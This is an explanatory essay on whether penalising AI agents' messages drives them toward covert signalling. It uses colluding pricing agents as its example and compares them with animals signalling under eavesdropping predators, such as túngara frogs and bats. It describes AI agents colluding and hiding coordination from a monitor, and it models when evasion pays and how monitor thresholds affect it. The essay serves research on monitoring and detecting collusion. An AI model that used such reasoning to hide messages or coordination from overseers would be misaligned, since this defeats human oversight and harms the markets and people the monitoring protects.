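# Does Monitoring Select for Covert Communication Between Learning Agents?

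## What would it mean for monitoring to select for covert communication?

Agents that learn from reward can develop ways to communicate, and an overseer who objects to what they coordinate on can penalise their messages. One possible result is covert communication, in which the agents keep signalling but in a form the overseer is less likely to notice. Biologists have long studied a similar problem in animals whose calls attract predators and parasites as well as mates.

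Suppose two software agents sell the same product in an online market, and their training rewards them for their joint profit. Each can send the other a short message before setting its price. They learn to announce high prices and stick to them. An overseer then adds a monitor, a program that reads every message, flags any that look like coordination, and fines the pair for each one. Training continues with the fines subtracted from the reward. Later, the monitor flags almost nothing. The agents may now be competing, or they may have found another way to keep prices high, and the overseer cannot tell which from the number of flags.

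### Signals, eavesdroppers and monitors

Evolutionary biologists define a signal by its history. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives Scott-Phillips's version, in which a signal is an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of this effect, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. A push is not a signal, because the other animal moves whether or not it has evolved a response to pushing. A predator's height is not a signal either. Prey may flee from a tall animal, but the predator did not evolve its height to affect them, and biologists call such a feature a cue. For software agents, learning takes the place of evolution, so a signal is an act or trait that carries information to a receiver and persists because of the receiver's response. The price announcements are signals in this sense, because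 if the partner ignored them, they would bring in no extra profit and nothing in training would preserve them.

*Host Call Frequency Drives Attractiveness to an Eavesdropping Micropredator* defines eavesdropping as unintended receivers detecting and exploiting a signal. Eavesdropping harms the sender, who cannot easily avoid it because the features that make a signal work also tend to expose it. According to *The Signaller's Dilemma*, males with more conspicuous songs attract more females, but predators and parasitoids (insects whose young grow in or on a host and kill it) often prefer the same songs.

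In the market, the overseer is the eavesdropper. Monitoring pressure is the expected penalty for signalling, calculated as the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss. If the monitor catches one announcement in five and the fine is 50, the pressure is 10 per announcement. An open signal is one the monitor can readily detect and read. A covert signal is one the intended receiver can use but the monitor is less likely to detect or read. Detectability is how well a given monitor can tell signalling from ordinary behaviour. A monitor that flags 80% of coordinating messages and 5% of innocent ones separates them well, while one that flags 5% of each cannot tell them apart.

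So a signal is covert only with respect to some monitor. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) defines a hidden message as one that contains more usable information for the receiver than for the monitor. The difference has to show up in how well each performs after seeing the message. The same message could therefore stop being covert if the monitor improved.

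### Selection by offspring and by reward

In evolution, heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common. If a quieter song draws fewer predators and still attracts enough mates, quiet singers will make up a larger part of the next generation.

Reinforcement learning instead uses reward, a number that the agent receives after it acts. The agent's policy gives each available action a probability in each situation, and training changes these probabilities to increase the total reward. REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods, lets the agent act for a number of episodes, adds up the reward from each, and then adjusts the policy, weighting the actions in an episode by that episode's total. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, actions that lead to high totals become more probable and actions that lead to low totals become less probable. When the monitor flags a message,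 the penalty lowers that episode's total, so messages of that kind become less probable. A message that had the same effect on the partner but escaped the monitor belongs to an episode with a higher total, so messages of that kind become more probable. The update includes no information about why one episode had a higher total.

The two processes have a mathematical form in common. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, note that continuous-time models of both can take the form of replicator equations. The simplest is

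dx/dt = x(f − F)

In biology, x is the share of the population that carries a variant, f is that variant's fitness, and F is the population's average fitness. In learning, x is the probability of an action, f is its expected reward, and F is the average reward under the current policy. In both cases, x grows when f is greater than F. Börgers and Sarin proved that the two processes are equivalent for one simple learning rule in the limit of very small steps, according to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026).

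The equation also implies that if x is zero it stays at zero, however large f would be. A covert signal has to occur at least occasionally, through mutation in animals or random exploration in learning agents, before selection can favour it. Learners that explore little can also settle on behaviour that does not earn the highest payoff. Geng and colleagues give an example with the donation game, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. In a single round, defecting always earns more. Yet learners that start out optimistic about cooperating can end up cooperating most of the time if their rate of random exploration is below 1 − √(c/b), which is one half when the benefit is four times the cost, because they try defecting too rarely to value it correctly. By the same reasoning, two agents might go on paying fines for open messages because they have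 hardly ever tried anything else.

Emergent communication is signalling that agents develop in training because it raises their reward. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) describes it as a setting in which designers leave the protocol, the language or both unspecified, and the agents develop them as they interact and learn. A penalty can change these agents' signals even if they have no concept of a monitor and no intention to hide anything.

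*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) shows that concealment can evolve in agents that seem too simple to intend to deceive. In the simulation, groups of ten robots searched an arena for food. Each robot could emit blue light that the others could see, and 33 numbers, called genes, determined how it moved and when it lit up. The best-performing 20% of robots in each generation became the parents of the next, for 500 generations, in 20 separate lines. At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so their light revealed its position and attracted competitors, although only eight robots could feed there. Selection then reduced the flashing near food, and by the last ten generations 61.5% of the robots never lit up there.

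The robots did not stop flashing near food entirely, though. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that still flashed near food lost less, and selection against flashing weakened. The same feedback could occur wherever the penalty depends on how much eavesdroppers rely on the signal, but an overseer's fixed fine does not depend on this.

### What a penalty can do

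Covert signalling is only one possible result of the overseer's fine, and animals show several of the others. *How enemies shape communication systems* (Bernal and Page, 2022) introduces a collection of studies on signallers with eavesdropping enemies, and the signallers' responses differ widely.

Open signalling may persist, or even become more conspicuous. Lehmann and Lakes-Harlan found that male bush-crickets and cicadas that call in groups may do best to sing fast and loud despite parasitoids that home in on the sound. A male who wins a mate quickly can stop calling, so he is exposed for less time.

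Signalling may stop temporarily or permanently. Some tropical katydids fall silent when they hear a hunting bat's echolocation, while others in the same forest do not react, and nobody yet knows why. Male field crickets in Hawaii lost their song altogether.

Signals may become covert when predators can detect them. Catfish and electric eels can sense the electric signals of weakly electric fish, and Stoddard and colleagues argue that these predators have selected for traits that make the signals harder to detect. Moths that court with sound call either softly for a long time or loudly for a short time. This may reduce the risk from bats, although researchers have assumed rather than shown that bats are their main enemy.

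This change is difficult because both agents must adapt. A new signal benefits neither of them until one sends it and the other responds. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) cites a theoretical result that mutual silence is evolutionarily stable, so communication may fail to appear even where both parties would benefit. If a fine drives two agents into silence, they could therefore stay silent. Selection also doesn't always favour covert signals when they are available. In the model of human groups in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, open signals can do better when people can choose their partners freely from a large pool. Whether selection favours a covert signal depends on its benefits, its drawbacks and how much risk it avoids.

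Finally, the agents may coordinate without messages. Each seller can see the other's prices and respond to them, and that alone can keep prices high. This is called tacit collusion. Acting and signalling can overlap here. In a model by Quinn, robots with no dedicated signalling channel came to communicate through the movements they used to coordinate.

| Outcome of the penalty | Flags from the monitor | Does the receiver still respond to messages? | Coordination |
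|---|---|---|---|
| Open signalling persists | Stay high | Yes | Continues |
| Signalling stops | Fall | No | Breaks down |
| Signals become covert | Fall | Yes | Continues |
| Agents coordinate without messages | Fall | No | Continues |

### Unreadable messages and covert ones

Agents that have never been penalised can also produce messages that people cannot follow. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents a fictional emergency. One agent could see and treat an alien patient's symptoms, while the other had the instructions, which changed each round, so the two had to talk. Every character they sent used up time. In 120 runs with three commercial models, the researchers compared a budget of 2,000 characters with one of 150, and gave half the pairs a separate channel for discussing past rounds.

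With the large budget, the agents kept to English. With the small budget and the discussion channel, they often invented compact codes that the researchers think most people would struggle to decode. Average perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on English predicts a text, rose from 320 to about 1,700. The task was fully cooperative and had no monitor. The agents were under pressure to keep messages short, and they agreed on their conventions openly in the discussion channel.

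These codes would still be a problem for an overseer who relied on people reading the messages, but they are conspicuous. The researchers' perplexity score would distinguish them from ordinary English, and outsiders can learn some of them. When the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions, one new pair of GPT 5.4 agents succeeded in 97% of rounds, compared with about 85% for the original pair. In a run with Opus 4.7, the success rate dropped from 94% to 55%, so some codes are much harder to learn than others.

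Biologists face the same ambiguity with quiet calls. Krebs and Dawkins argued in 1984 that when signaller and receiver share an interest, signals should evolve to take little effort, like "conspiratorial whispers". Noble explored this idea in simulations in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*. A call between allies may be quiet because the listener is attentive and a louder call would waste effort, so quietness alone is not evidence of a predator.

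### What would count as evidence

To attribute a covert signal to monitoring, an experimenter has to compare agents trained with and without the penalty, keeping the task, the message budget and the amount of training the same. Mitri and colleagues had a control of this type, in which the robots flashed at random throughout and only their other behaviour evolved. This comparison showed that the drop in information resulted from letting the flashing evolve. They also used 20 separate lines, which matters because robot populations that start under identical conditions can arrive at different signalling strategies, as Wischmann and colleagues found, and a single pair of agents could drift into an odd code by chance.

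The experimenter must also show that the receiver still responds. Researchers distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what another agent does. The first can occur without the second. In one test in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), the receiver got random messages in place of the real ones, so the real ones could not have influenced anything. The senders' messages still correlated with their actions as strongly as in normal training. This happened because the network computed actions and messages from shared features, and the correlation vanished when the researchers used separate networks for the two. A monitor looking for patterns in the messages could have mistaken this correlation for a code.

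A more direct test is to alter a message and see whether the receiver acts differently. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, rewords a logged message without changing its meaning and compares the partner's reaction with that of an uninvolved agent in the same position. If only the partner's behaviour changes, the wording carried something that only the partner could use. However, the partners in that study received their convention in an instruction, so the experiment can show that the test detects covert signalling, but not that a penalty would produce it.

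The messages must also become harder to detect, and a drop in flags alone does not show that they have. If agents send half as many coordinating messages, a monitor that is just as good at recognising them will flag about half as many. The right test is to run the same unchanged monitor on messages shown to influence the receiver, comparing agents trained with the penalty to agents trained without it, and to check its false alarms on innocent messages too. A second monitor that was not used in training would help show whether the signals have become harder to detect in general or only harder for the first monitor to detect.

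## When does a covert signal pay better than an open one, or than silence?

A quiet call reaches fewer mates than a loud one, and a partner can easily miss or misread a disguised message. Switching to a covert signal therefore benefits the sender only if the penalties it avoids outweigh these losses. A simple payoff model, with invented numbers for illustration, makes the comparison exact.

### A payoff model

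Let B be the benefit a sender gets when its partner responds to an open signal, and L the loss it suffers if the eavesdropper detects the signal. The chance of detection is p_o for an open signal and p_c for a covert one. A covert signal keeps only a share γ (gamma) of the benefit and has an extra cost k, such as the effort of composing it. The average payoffs are:

- Open signal: B − p_o·L
- Covert signal: γB − k − p_c·L
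- Silence: 0

The products p_o·L and p_c·L are the monitoring pressures on the two kinds of signal.

When L is zero, the open signal pays best. As L rises, both signals become less valuable, but the open one loses value faster because the eavesdropper detects it more often. The two are worth the same when

L = [(1 − γ)B + k] / (p_o − p_c)

Beyond this point the covert signal beats the open one, but by then silence may beat both. The open signal's payoff reaches zero at L = B/p_o, and the covert signal's at L = (γB − k)/p_c. If the covert signal reaches zero later, it is the best choice for some range of penalties. If it reaches zero first, it is never the best choice, because it also started lower and both payoffs fall in straight lines. So some penalty makes covert signalling the best choice only if

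(γB − k)/p_c > B/p_o

Equivalently, p_c/p_o < γ − k/B, where the right-hand side is the fraction of the open signal's value that the covert signal retains after its extra cost. If that fraction is one half, the covert signal must be less than half as likely to be detected as the open one.

Suppose that, in the pricing example, an open announcement is worth 10 to the seller who sends it. A covert one is worth 60% of that, minus 1 for composing it, which leaves 5 before any fines. The monitor catches half of the open announcements. The table compares a monitor that catches 10% of the covert ones with one that catches 40%.

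| Fine (L) | Open signal | Covert signal, 10% caught | Covert signal, 40% caught | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 50 | −15 | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| 60 | −20 | −1 | −19 | 0 |

With the first monitor, open signalling pays best up to a fine of 12.5, covert signalling between 12.5 and 50, and silence above 50. With the second, open signalling pays best up to a fine of 20 and silence above 20, so covert signalling is never the best choice. This happens whenever the monitor catches at least 25% of covert announcements.

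A larger fine doesn't always move the sellers closer to silence. Raising it from 10 to 30 against the first monitor moves them from open to covert signalling, and only a fine above 50 makes silence the better choice. If the monitor gets better at catching only open announcements, sellers switch to covert signalling at a lower fine. If it caught all the open announcements and still only 10% of the covert ones, covert signalling would pay best from a fine of about 5.6 instead of 12.5. The overseer could instead fine covert messages more heavily than open ones. If the covert fine were 2.5 times the open fine, covert signalling would not pay best at any fine, even though the monitor still missed 90% of the covert messages.

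The sellers may also earn something by staying silent. If they can earn 3 through tacit collusion, covert signalling pays best only for fines between 12.5 and 20. If they can earn more than 3.75, it never pays best. Animals have options besides signalling and silence. According to *Ripple effects in a communication network*, prey have evolved counter-attacks and evasive behaviour against eavesdropping enemies, as well as private signals.

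### Conspiratorial whispers

The model assumes that a covert signal takes extra effort. If it takes less effort than an open one, k is negative, and the covert signal can be the best option even without a penalty. Krebs and Dawkins had this case in mind when they wrote of conspiratorial whispers.

Krebs and Dawkins distinguish two kinds of relationship between signaller and receiver. When their interests conflict, the signaller tries to manipulate the receiver, and selection makes receivers harder to persuade. A dog may bare its teeth to scare off a rival when it has no intention of fighting. If rivals learn to ignore bared teeth, the dog has to add growling and raised hair, and the display takes more and more effort. When both animals gain from the response, as when a bee tells its hive-mates about a good patch of flowers, the receiver has no reason to resist. Selection then favours receivers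 that respond to slight signals and signallers that spend as little energy as they can while still getting through. Krebs and Dawkins thought biologists might have overlooked many such signals because loud displays are easier to notice.

Few people had modelled this argument in detail when Noble tested it. His thesis chapter, *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, suggests that biologists had accepted it anyway because it followed so naturally from the idea of selfish genes.

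Noble's first game resembles a food call. One animal knows whether there is food, which is present half the time, and can call or stay silent. A second animal hears only whether there was a call, and can approach or stay where it is. Calling lowers the first animal's fitness by 1, and approaching lowers the second's by 1. If there is food and the second animal approaches, the first animal's fitness also changes by one amount and the second's by another. Either amount can be negative, since the first animal may lose by sharing. Their interests conflict when one amount is positive and the other negative.

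Noble simulated populations of 100 animals that inherited rules for both calling and responding. In each generation they played 500 games between random partners, and animals with higher scores had more offspring. He tried every pair of whole-number payoffs from −5 to 5, with 25 runs of 500 generations for each pair. Stable communication required both animals to gain more from the response than they lost by calling or approaching. It never appeared when their interests conflicted, so this game produced no costly arms races.

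A second version let Noble look for whispers, because calls varied continuously in cost and each receiver had a threshold for how costly a call had to be before it would approach. He fixed the caller's payoff at 5 and varied the receiver's. Call costs were highest when the receiver's payoff was about 1, which only just covered the cost of approaching. As the receiver's payoff rose, call costs and thresholds fell. Populations that started with low-cost calls, at 1, evolved costlier ones for all but the highest receiver payoffs.

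Noble's modified theory keeps both whispers and what he calls "expensive hype", but places them in the cooperative region, where both sides gain. Whispers evolve when both gain a lot, and hype evolves when the signaller gains a lot and the receiver barely gains. He predicted, for instance, that chicks should beg more loudly to their fathers than to their mothers if the father is less likely to be their real parent.

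In this model the only drawback of a high-effort call is the energy it uses, and no one eavesdrops. Still, the result suggests that the receiver's stake matters for covert signalling too. If the two sellers split their extra profit evenly, each has a reason to attend to a faint message. But if one gets almost all of it, the other may respond only to a more emphatic message, which a monitor would probably catch more easily.

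Birds also sing quietly in situations that do not fit Krebs and Dawkins's arms-race argument, which implies that rivals about to fight should use signals that take a lot of effort, because their interests conflict. *Quiet threats* reviews evidence that soft songs or calls are the best predictors of an imminent attack in many species, although they seem easy to produce and to fake. *Quiet song in song birds* (1998) suggests that birds in courtship or a territorial dispute are vulnerable to predators and eavesdropping neighbours, which should select for songs that don't carry far. In the payoff model, a bird that whispers to save effort has a low k. A bird that whispers to avoid listeners has a low p_c, and only this bird should get quieter when eavesdroppers become more dangerous.

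### Covert signals among people

People can have reasons to signal covertly even when nobody is trying to catch them. A politician may use a phrase with a special meaning that only supporters recognise, and a joke may depend on knowledge that only some listeners share. Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath modelled this behaviour in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*. In their account, people who signal their values openly find similar people more easily, but are disliked by dissimilar people they may later have to work with.

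A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a teacher assigns project partners at random, and a share s of the class has the same outlook as a given student. If the student signals this outlook openly, a similar partner provides a benefit β (beta), while a dissimilar partner's dislike costs the student 1. A covert signal provides only γβ with a similar partner, but a dissimilar partner doesn't notice it. The open signal is worth sβ − (1 − s) on average and the covert one sγβ, so the covert signal is better when

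(1 − s)/s > β(1 − γ)

If half the class is similar and the benefit is 2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2(1 − γ), so the covert signal does better if it keeps more than half of the benefit. If 80% of the class is similar, it has to keep more than 87.5%, because an open signal would offend fewer people.

The full model separates the two effects that this calculation combines. Open signals reach a fraction R of everyone, and covert signals reach a smaller fraction r of similar people and nobody else. Each receiver then likes, dislikes or feels neutral towards the signaller. "Generous" receivers stay neutral if no signal reaches them, while "churlish" ones dislike anyone who has not shown that they are similar. People then interact in two settings. When they can choose partners, liking makes a pair more likely to form, and only similar pairs earn a payoff. When they must work with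 whoever is available, similarity no longer matters, but a partner's dislike lowers a person's payoff, and mutual dislike lowers it further.

With free choice, open signals always do better because they sort people more accurately. With forced choice, the result depends on what receivers do when they hear nothing. Covert signals do better if the proportion of churlish receivers is below

(1 − s)/(1 − s·r/R)

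If half the population is similar and covert signals reach half as many of them as open signals do, this limit is two thirds. When nearly everyone is churlish, a signal that people miss is as harmful as one that offends them, and people miss covert signals more often. But forced choice also selects for generous receivers, because disliking a partner one can't avoid only makes the work harder, and this selection helps covert signals.

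When both settings matter equally, small changes can reverse the outcome. In one example, 10% of people are similar, and covert signals reach a quarter as many of them as open signals do. Liking someone multiplies the odds of pairing with them by 1.1, and disliking them multiplies the odds by 0.9. Under these conditions, covert signals take over the population. If the 0.9 drops to 0.6, meaning people are better at avoiding those they dislike, open signals take over instead. With other values, both coexist. Making dislike more harmful favours covert signals up to a point, but not enough to offset the advantage of open signals when most people are similar.

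This loss differs from an overseer's penalty in three ways. It comes from potential partners, so its size depends on how many of them are dissimilar, whereas an overseer can fine two agents who agree about everything. Dissimilar people in the model never notice a covert signal, which amounts to setting p_c at zero, while a monitor will usually catch some. And everyone in the model signals either openly or covertly, so a larger loss can't make anyone stay silent. Smaldino and colleagues thought that if dissimilar people sometimes noticed covert signals, their main results would hold, but people who didn't signal at all might do better.

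An overseer could also copy the churlish receivers and penalise every message it can't identify as harmless. That would remove much of the advantage of going unnoticed, but it would also penalise agents whose harmless messages are hard to read, such as the compact codes in *GlossoGen*.

Some evidence for the theory comes from social media. According to UC Merced, where Smaldino works, he and his collaborators examined a large sample of tweets and found that covert political signals were more common when people perceived their audience as politically diverse. This supports the idea that the mix of listeners matters. But a perceived audience is a milder pressure than a monitor that issues fines, and people on social media already share a language and many references they can use to build covert signals.

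### Getting a covert signal started

The payoffs so far assume that the receiver understands the covert signal, but it usually doesn't when a sender first tries one. Let y be the chance that the receiver responds. A new covert signal then has an expected payoff of yγB − k − p_c·L, because the sender bears the effort and the risk of fines even if the receiver doesn't respond.

Suppose the two sellers face a fine of 15 and the monitor that catches 10% of covert messages. An open announcement is worth 2.5. An established covert signal would be worth 3.5, so both would gain by switching. But the first covert message, which the partner ignores, is worth −2.5. The sender does better staying with open announcements until the partner responds to more than five sixths of covert messages, and the partner has no reason to learn a response to messages it almost never gets.

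Biologists have the same problem in explaining how any communication begins. Blythe, in *Evolution of communication by natural selection*, calls it a chicken-and-egg problem, because neither a costly signal nor a costly response will evolve unless the other already exists. Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, in *How do communication systems emerge?*, describe two ways out. In ritualisation, receivers first respond to a cue, which later becomes a signal. For example, rivals first respond to a dog's bared teeth as a sign that it is about to bite, and dogs later bare their teeth to scare rivals. In sensory manipulation, a new signal exploits a response that receivers already have. Ritualisation seems to be more common in nature, which Blythe attributes to the fact that a signal can be dishonest in a way that a response cannot.

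Noble compared the conditions for keeping a signal with those for starting one by beginning some populations with honest calling and others with none. With a receiver payoff above 2, honest calling lasted where it already existed but did not develop in populations that started silent. Food was present half the time, so receivers in the silent populations could profit by approaching every time without waiting for a call, and callers then had nothing to gain by calling. This strategy, which Noble named "blind optimism", was stable even though communication would have given the population a higher average payoff. Two sellers could end up in a similar position if each kept prices high whatever the other announced.

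Noble also tried a version that allowed sensory manipulation. Receivers got a bonus for having a low response threshold, as they might if they used the same sense to find food. Communication became much more reliable where both sides gained, and it also evolved in some cases where only the caller gained. This suggests that agents are more likely to find a covert signal if it resembles something their partner already responds to.

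Agents may also move from an open signal to a covert one gradually, by making the signal slightly less conspicuous at each step. If benefit, cost and detection all change in proportion along the way, each step raises the payoff whenever the fine is above 12.5, the same threshold as for the whole switch, so the agents don't have to go through a stage of useless messages. This works only if the intermediate forms carry the information. An animal can sing a little more softly, but a message in a different code may be useless until the partner knows the whole code.

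People have another way around the problem. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, explain that humans can "signal signalhood", that is, show that they intend to communicate. A listener who doesn't know a signal can then at least try to work it out. Agents that already have a language could perhaps do the same, or agree on a code in advance. A monitor that reads that conversation may also learn the code.

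### When the eavesdropper adapts

The detection chances p_o and p_c are not fixed either. A predator that goes hungry because its prey has become quieter is under selection to hear better, and an overseer can retrain a monitor. Biologists work out how much detection can improve using signal detection theory, in which an eavesdropper must separate meaningful sounds from background noise and responds when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

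*The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) uses this theory to model animals that flee when they hear another species' alarm call. These listeners don't harm the caller, but they face the same trade-off as a predator or monitor. Fleeing when there is no danger wastes energy and feeding time, so the best threshold depends on how dangerous it would be to miss a warning. Hornbills, for example, respond to monkeys' alarm calls for crowned eagles, which hunt both, but ignore the monkeys' calls for leopards, which rarely threaten the birds. When predators are extremely common in the model, ignoring alarm calls can even be the best strategy, because an animal that kept fleeing would run out of energy.

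The same reasoning applies to the sellers' monitor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it gives each message a suspicion score. Scores average 0 for innocent messages, 0.72 for covert ones and 2 for open ones, and each type's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the monitor flags every message that scores above 2, it catches 50% of open messages and 10% of covert ones, as before, and wrongly flags about 2% of innocent ones.

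If the overseer lowers the threshold from 2 to 1, the monitor catches 84% of open messages and 39% of covert ones, and the range of fines for which covert signalling pays best shrinks from 12.5–50 to about 11.1–12.8. But the monitor also flags 16% of innocent messages, seven times as many as before. The overseer could instead leave the threshold at 2 and make the monitor better at recognising the covert form. If this raised the average score of covert messages from 0.72 to 1.33, the monitor would catch a quarter of them and covert signalling would no longer pay best at any fine, with no increase in false alarms. The agents might then find another form that the monitor scores lower, but each new form would work only if a partner responded to it.

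## Why do túngara frogs keep calling loudly when bats are listening?

The túngara frog, a small frog of Central and South America, is a classic example of an animal that keeps signalling openly while a predator listens. Males gather in shallow ponds after dark and call to attract females, and the fringe-lipped bat finds them by the same calls. In the payoff model, a loud call should persist if it attracts many more mates than a less conspicuous one, or if males can reduce the danger another way. Both seem true of these frogs, although results from recent and older experiments differ on which parts of the call matter most.

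### A call with two audiences

Every call begins with a whine, a continuous note that falls in pitch. The male can then add one or more chucks, short bursts covering a wide range of frequencies. A whine alone is known as a simple call, and a whine with chucks as a complex call. Males in a chorus call about every 1.7 seconds, according to *Cadences of the collective*, and they call faster and add more chucks when they hear nearby rivals.

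Females strongly prefer complex calls. In 3,662 tests, females chose between a whine alone and a whine with one chuck, and 86% chose the one with the chuck. *Cadences of the collective* reports that complex calls are five times as attractive as simple ones.

These calls also attract bats. Tuttle and Ryan reported in 1981 that fringe-lipped bats can select prey from the mating call alone. According to *Trachops cirrhosus*, an account of the species, the bats can tell edible frogs from poisonous ones, and frogs of a suitable size from those too large to capture. The bats also prefer louder calls to quieter ones and fast callers to slow ones. In 1982 Ryan, Tuttle and Rand reported that they prefer complex calls as well.

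Background noise does not seem to confuse the bats much. In *Consistent decisions of a predator facing potentially poisonous prey*, Galletta, James and colleagues synthesised calls that blended the túngara frog's with a poisonous toad's. They played the blends to six bats, sometimes with the noise of a frog chorus or the sound of another bat chewing. The added sounds made little difference to which blends the bats attacked.

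Chucks may attract bats because they make a frog easier to catch. *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness* (Leavell, Aparicio and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that chucks help bats locate a caller in complex surroundings. In other experiments, researchers altered simple calls so that each had one acoustic property of a complex call, to test whether that property alone attracted bats. Only longer duration had any effect, and the evidence for it was weak. The researchers concluded that bats probably prefer complex calls because following them benefits the bats, for example by leading to more captures. If so, a male would gain little from replacing the chuck with another sound that females liked, because bats could learn to follow that sound too.

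Bats can also detect a calling male by the movement of his vocal sac, a pouch of skin under the mouth that inflates and deflates with each call. Females choose a model frog with a moving sac three times as often as one without. In a 2014 experiment, researchers placed two model frogs above a loudspeaker playing a complex call. One had an artificial sac that inflated in time with the call. All ten wild-caught bats attacked that model first, and in later trials it received 56% more attacks than the other. A sac that stayed inflated had no such effect, so the bats were responding to the movement.

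The researchers then tested which sense the bats were using. In the dark, the bats still preferred the moving sac. The preference disappeared when clear plastic spheres covered the sacs, which let the bats see the movement but not detect it by echolocation. Females watch the sac and bats detect it from echoes, so the frogs cannot hide it from bats by displaying in darker places.

### Do more chucks attract more females?

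Predators may be one reason males don't add many more chucks, even though one is so attractive. Akre and colleagues found another, which the University of Texas at Austin described in *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males* (2011). Females compare numbers of chucks by their ratio, so they notice the difference between one chuck and two much more easily than the difference between five and six. Each additional chuck therefore brings a male less benefit than the one before.

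Bats seem to compare calls in a similar way. According to Leavell and colleagues, the proportion of chucks between two males explained 84% of the variation in females' preferences in that study and 74% of the variation in bats' preferences. If bats also respond to ratios, each additional chuck adds less danger and less benefit than the one before. Fading benefits would then explain why males stop at a few chucks better than rising danger would, as long as each chuck takes some effort. But this doesn't show that females limit the call more than predators do. In the university's account, females can also set a limit, but predation is still an enormous danger.

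Leavell and colleagues' newer experiment found no effect of chuck number on its own. The researchers built playbacks from recordings of wild males that differed in how fast they called, how many chucks they added and how often they swatted at biting midges. Each playback included the ripples a real frog makes in the water, and competed with an average male calling every two seconds with one chuck. They tested 32 females on eight playbacks and five bats on 17.

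When call rate increased by one standard deviation, a female's odds of choosing the playback rose by a factor of 2.6 and a bat's by a factor of 1.4. The number of chucks alone had no detectable effect on either, which surprised the researchers. There was moderate evidence, though, that swatting less often improved a male's chances with females when his calls had fewer chucks. The researchers suggest that ripples may have changed how females and bats responded, since most earlier tests used sound alone. Another possible reason is that their playbacks varied several features at once, in only eight combinations for the females, while earlier tests had isolated the chucks. There is still strong evidence that a first chuck attracts females, but it is uncertain how much further chucks help in a real pond.

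Calling faster improved a male's chances with females more than it increased his chances of attracting a bat, which helps explain why males call so fast. But the females and bats were choosing between two loudspeakers, so the results don't show how many frogs bats catch in a night. Being caught is also a greater loss than missing one female, because a male that survives can try again.

### Staying loud and avoiding the bat

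A male could become less conspicuous by leaving out the chucks. Suppose a plain whine takes the same effort as a complex call but brings one fifth of the benefit. In the payoff model, the whine could then be the best choice at some level of danger only if it carried less than a fifth of the risk. Bats prefer calls with chucks when they have a choice, but they can also hear a plain whine.

One bat's choices do suggest that the difference in risk could be large. In *Ripple effects in a communication network*, it chose a fast caller with chucks over a slower caller without them in 19 of 20 trials. The researchers treat this as an anecdote, since they tested only one bat this way and the two calls also differed in speed. Even if other bats did the same, the plain caller would be safe only because his neighbour was more attractive to them. If all the males stopped adding chucks, the bats would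 have only plain callers to hunt.

The females' fivefold preference also describes a choice between two callers. A male with no rivals nearby probably loses less by leaving out the chucks, because females have no other caller to choose. This fits with males adding more chucks as competition increases.

Males can also call from safer places. *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal* (Halfwerk, Smit and colleagues, 2017) reports that males calling from water only a few millimetres deep face less predation. The researchers changed the water level and found that in shallower water a male cannot float as well or inflate his vocal sac as far, so his call is quieter, less complex and less attractive to females. The safer call also reaches its intended audience poorly, which corresponds to a low γ in the payoff model.

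A male can interrupt his call instead of changing it. When he notices a bat approaching, he stops calling and may duck under the water. He gives up a few seconds of calling rather than a large share of his attractiveness. Suppose, for illustration, that this saves him from four out of five attacks that would otherwise succeed, whichever call he was using. His average loss from being overheard then falls to a fifth, so the danger would have to be five times as great to make switching to a covert call worthwhile. Falling silent does not protect him completely, because the ripples from his last call keep spreading for a short time and bats can detect them by echolocation.

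Other animals also adjust to danger as it arises. Male lesser waxmoths attract females with ultrasound and typically stop when they hear a bat's echolocation. In *The influence of predation risk on mate signaling and mate choice*, Edomwande and Barbosa (2020) played predator sounds to males that were alone, among simulated attractive rivals or among simulated unattractive ones. How much risk a male took depended on whether he had rivals and how attractive they were. Competition can therefore affect how a signaller responds to an eavesdropper, even when the eavesdropper is equally dangerous.

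Pug-nosed tree frogs have a defence that lets them keep calling while enemies listen. Túngara males in small choruses take turns, but male pug-nosed tree frogs call almost in unison. Legett, Page and Bernal found that when two calls nearly coincide, bats and midges tend to go towards the one that started first, so a male who calls just after his neighbour attracts fewer of them, but the neighbour gets no such protection. This auditory illusion affects female tree frogs less, so the later caller loses little of his appeal to mates. Every eavesdropper in range can still hear his call but has more trouble locating it.

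### How one male's defence affects another

Like bats, frog-biting midges follow the calls of túngara frogs. These blood-sucking flies have wings one or two millimetres long, and hundreds can attack a male in half an hour. He swats at them with his arms and legs, which takes time away from calling, so he calls more slowly and adds fewer chucks.

Swatting also makes ripples, and a rival may react as if they came from a competing call. In *Ripple effects in a communication network*, researchers placed 29 males, one at a time, in a pool and played them recorded ripples. Males produced an average of 0.44 more chucks per call in response to strong swat ripples and 0.13 more in response to weak ones, compared with 0.64 more in response to another male's call played with its ripples. They also called slightly faster in response to either strength of swat ripple.

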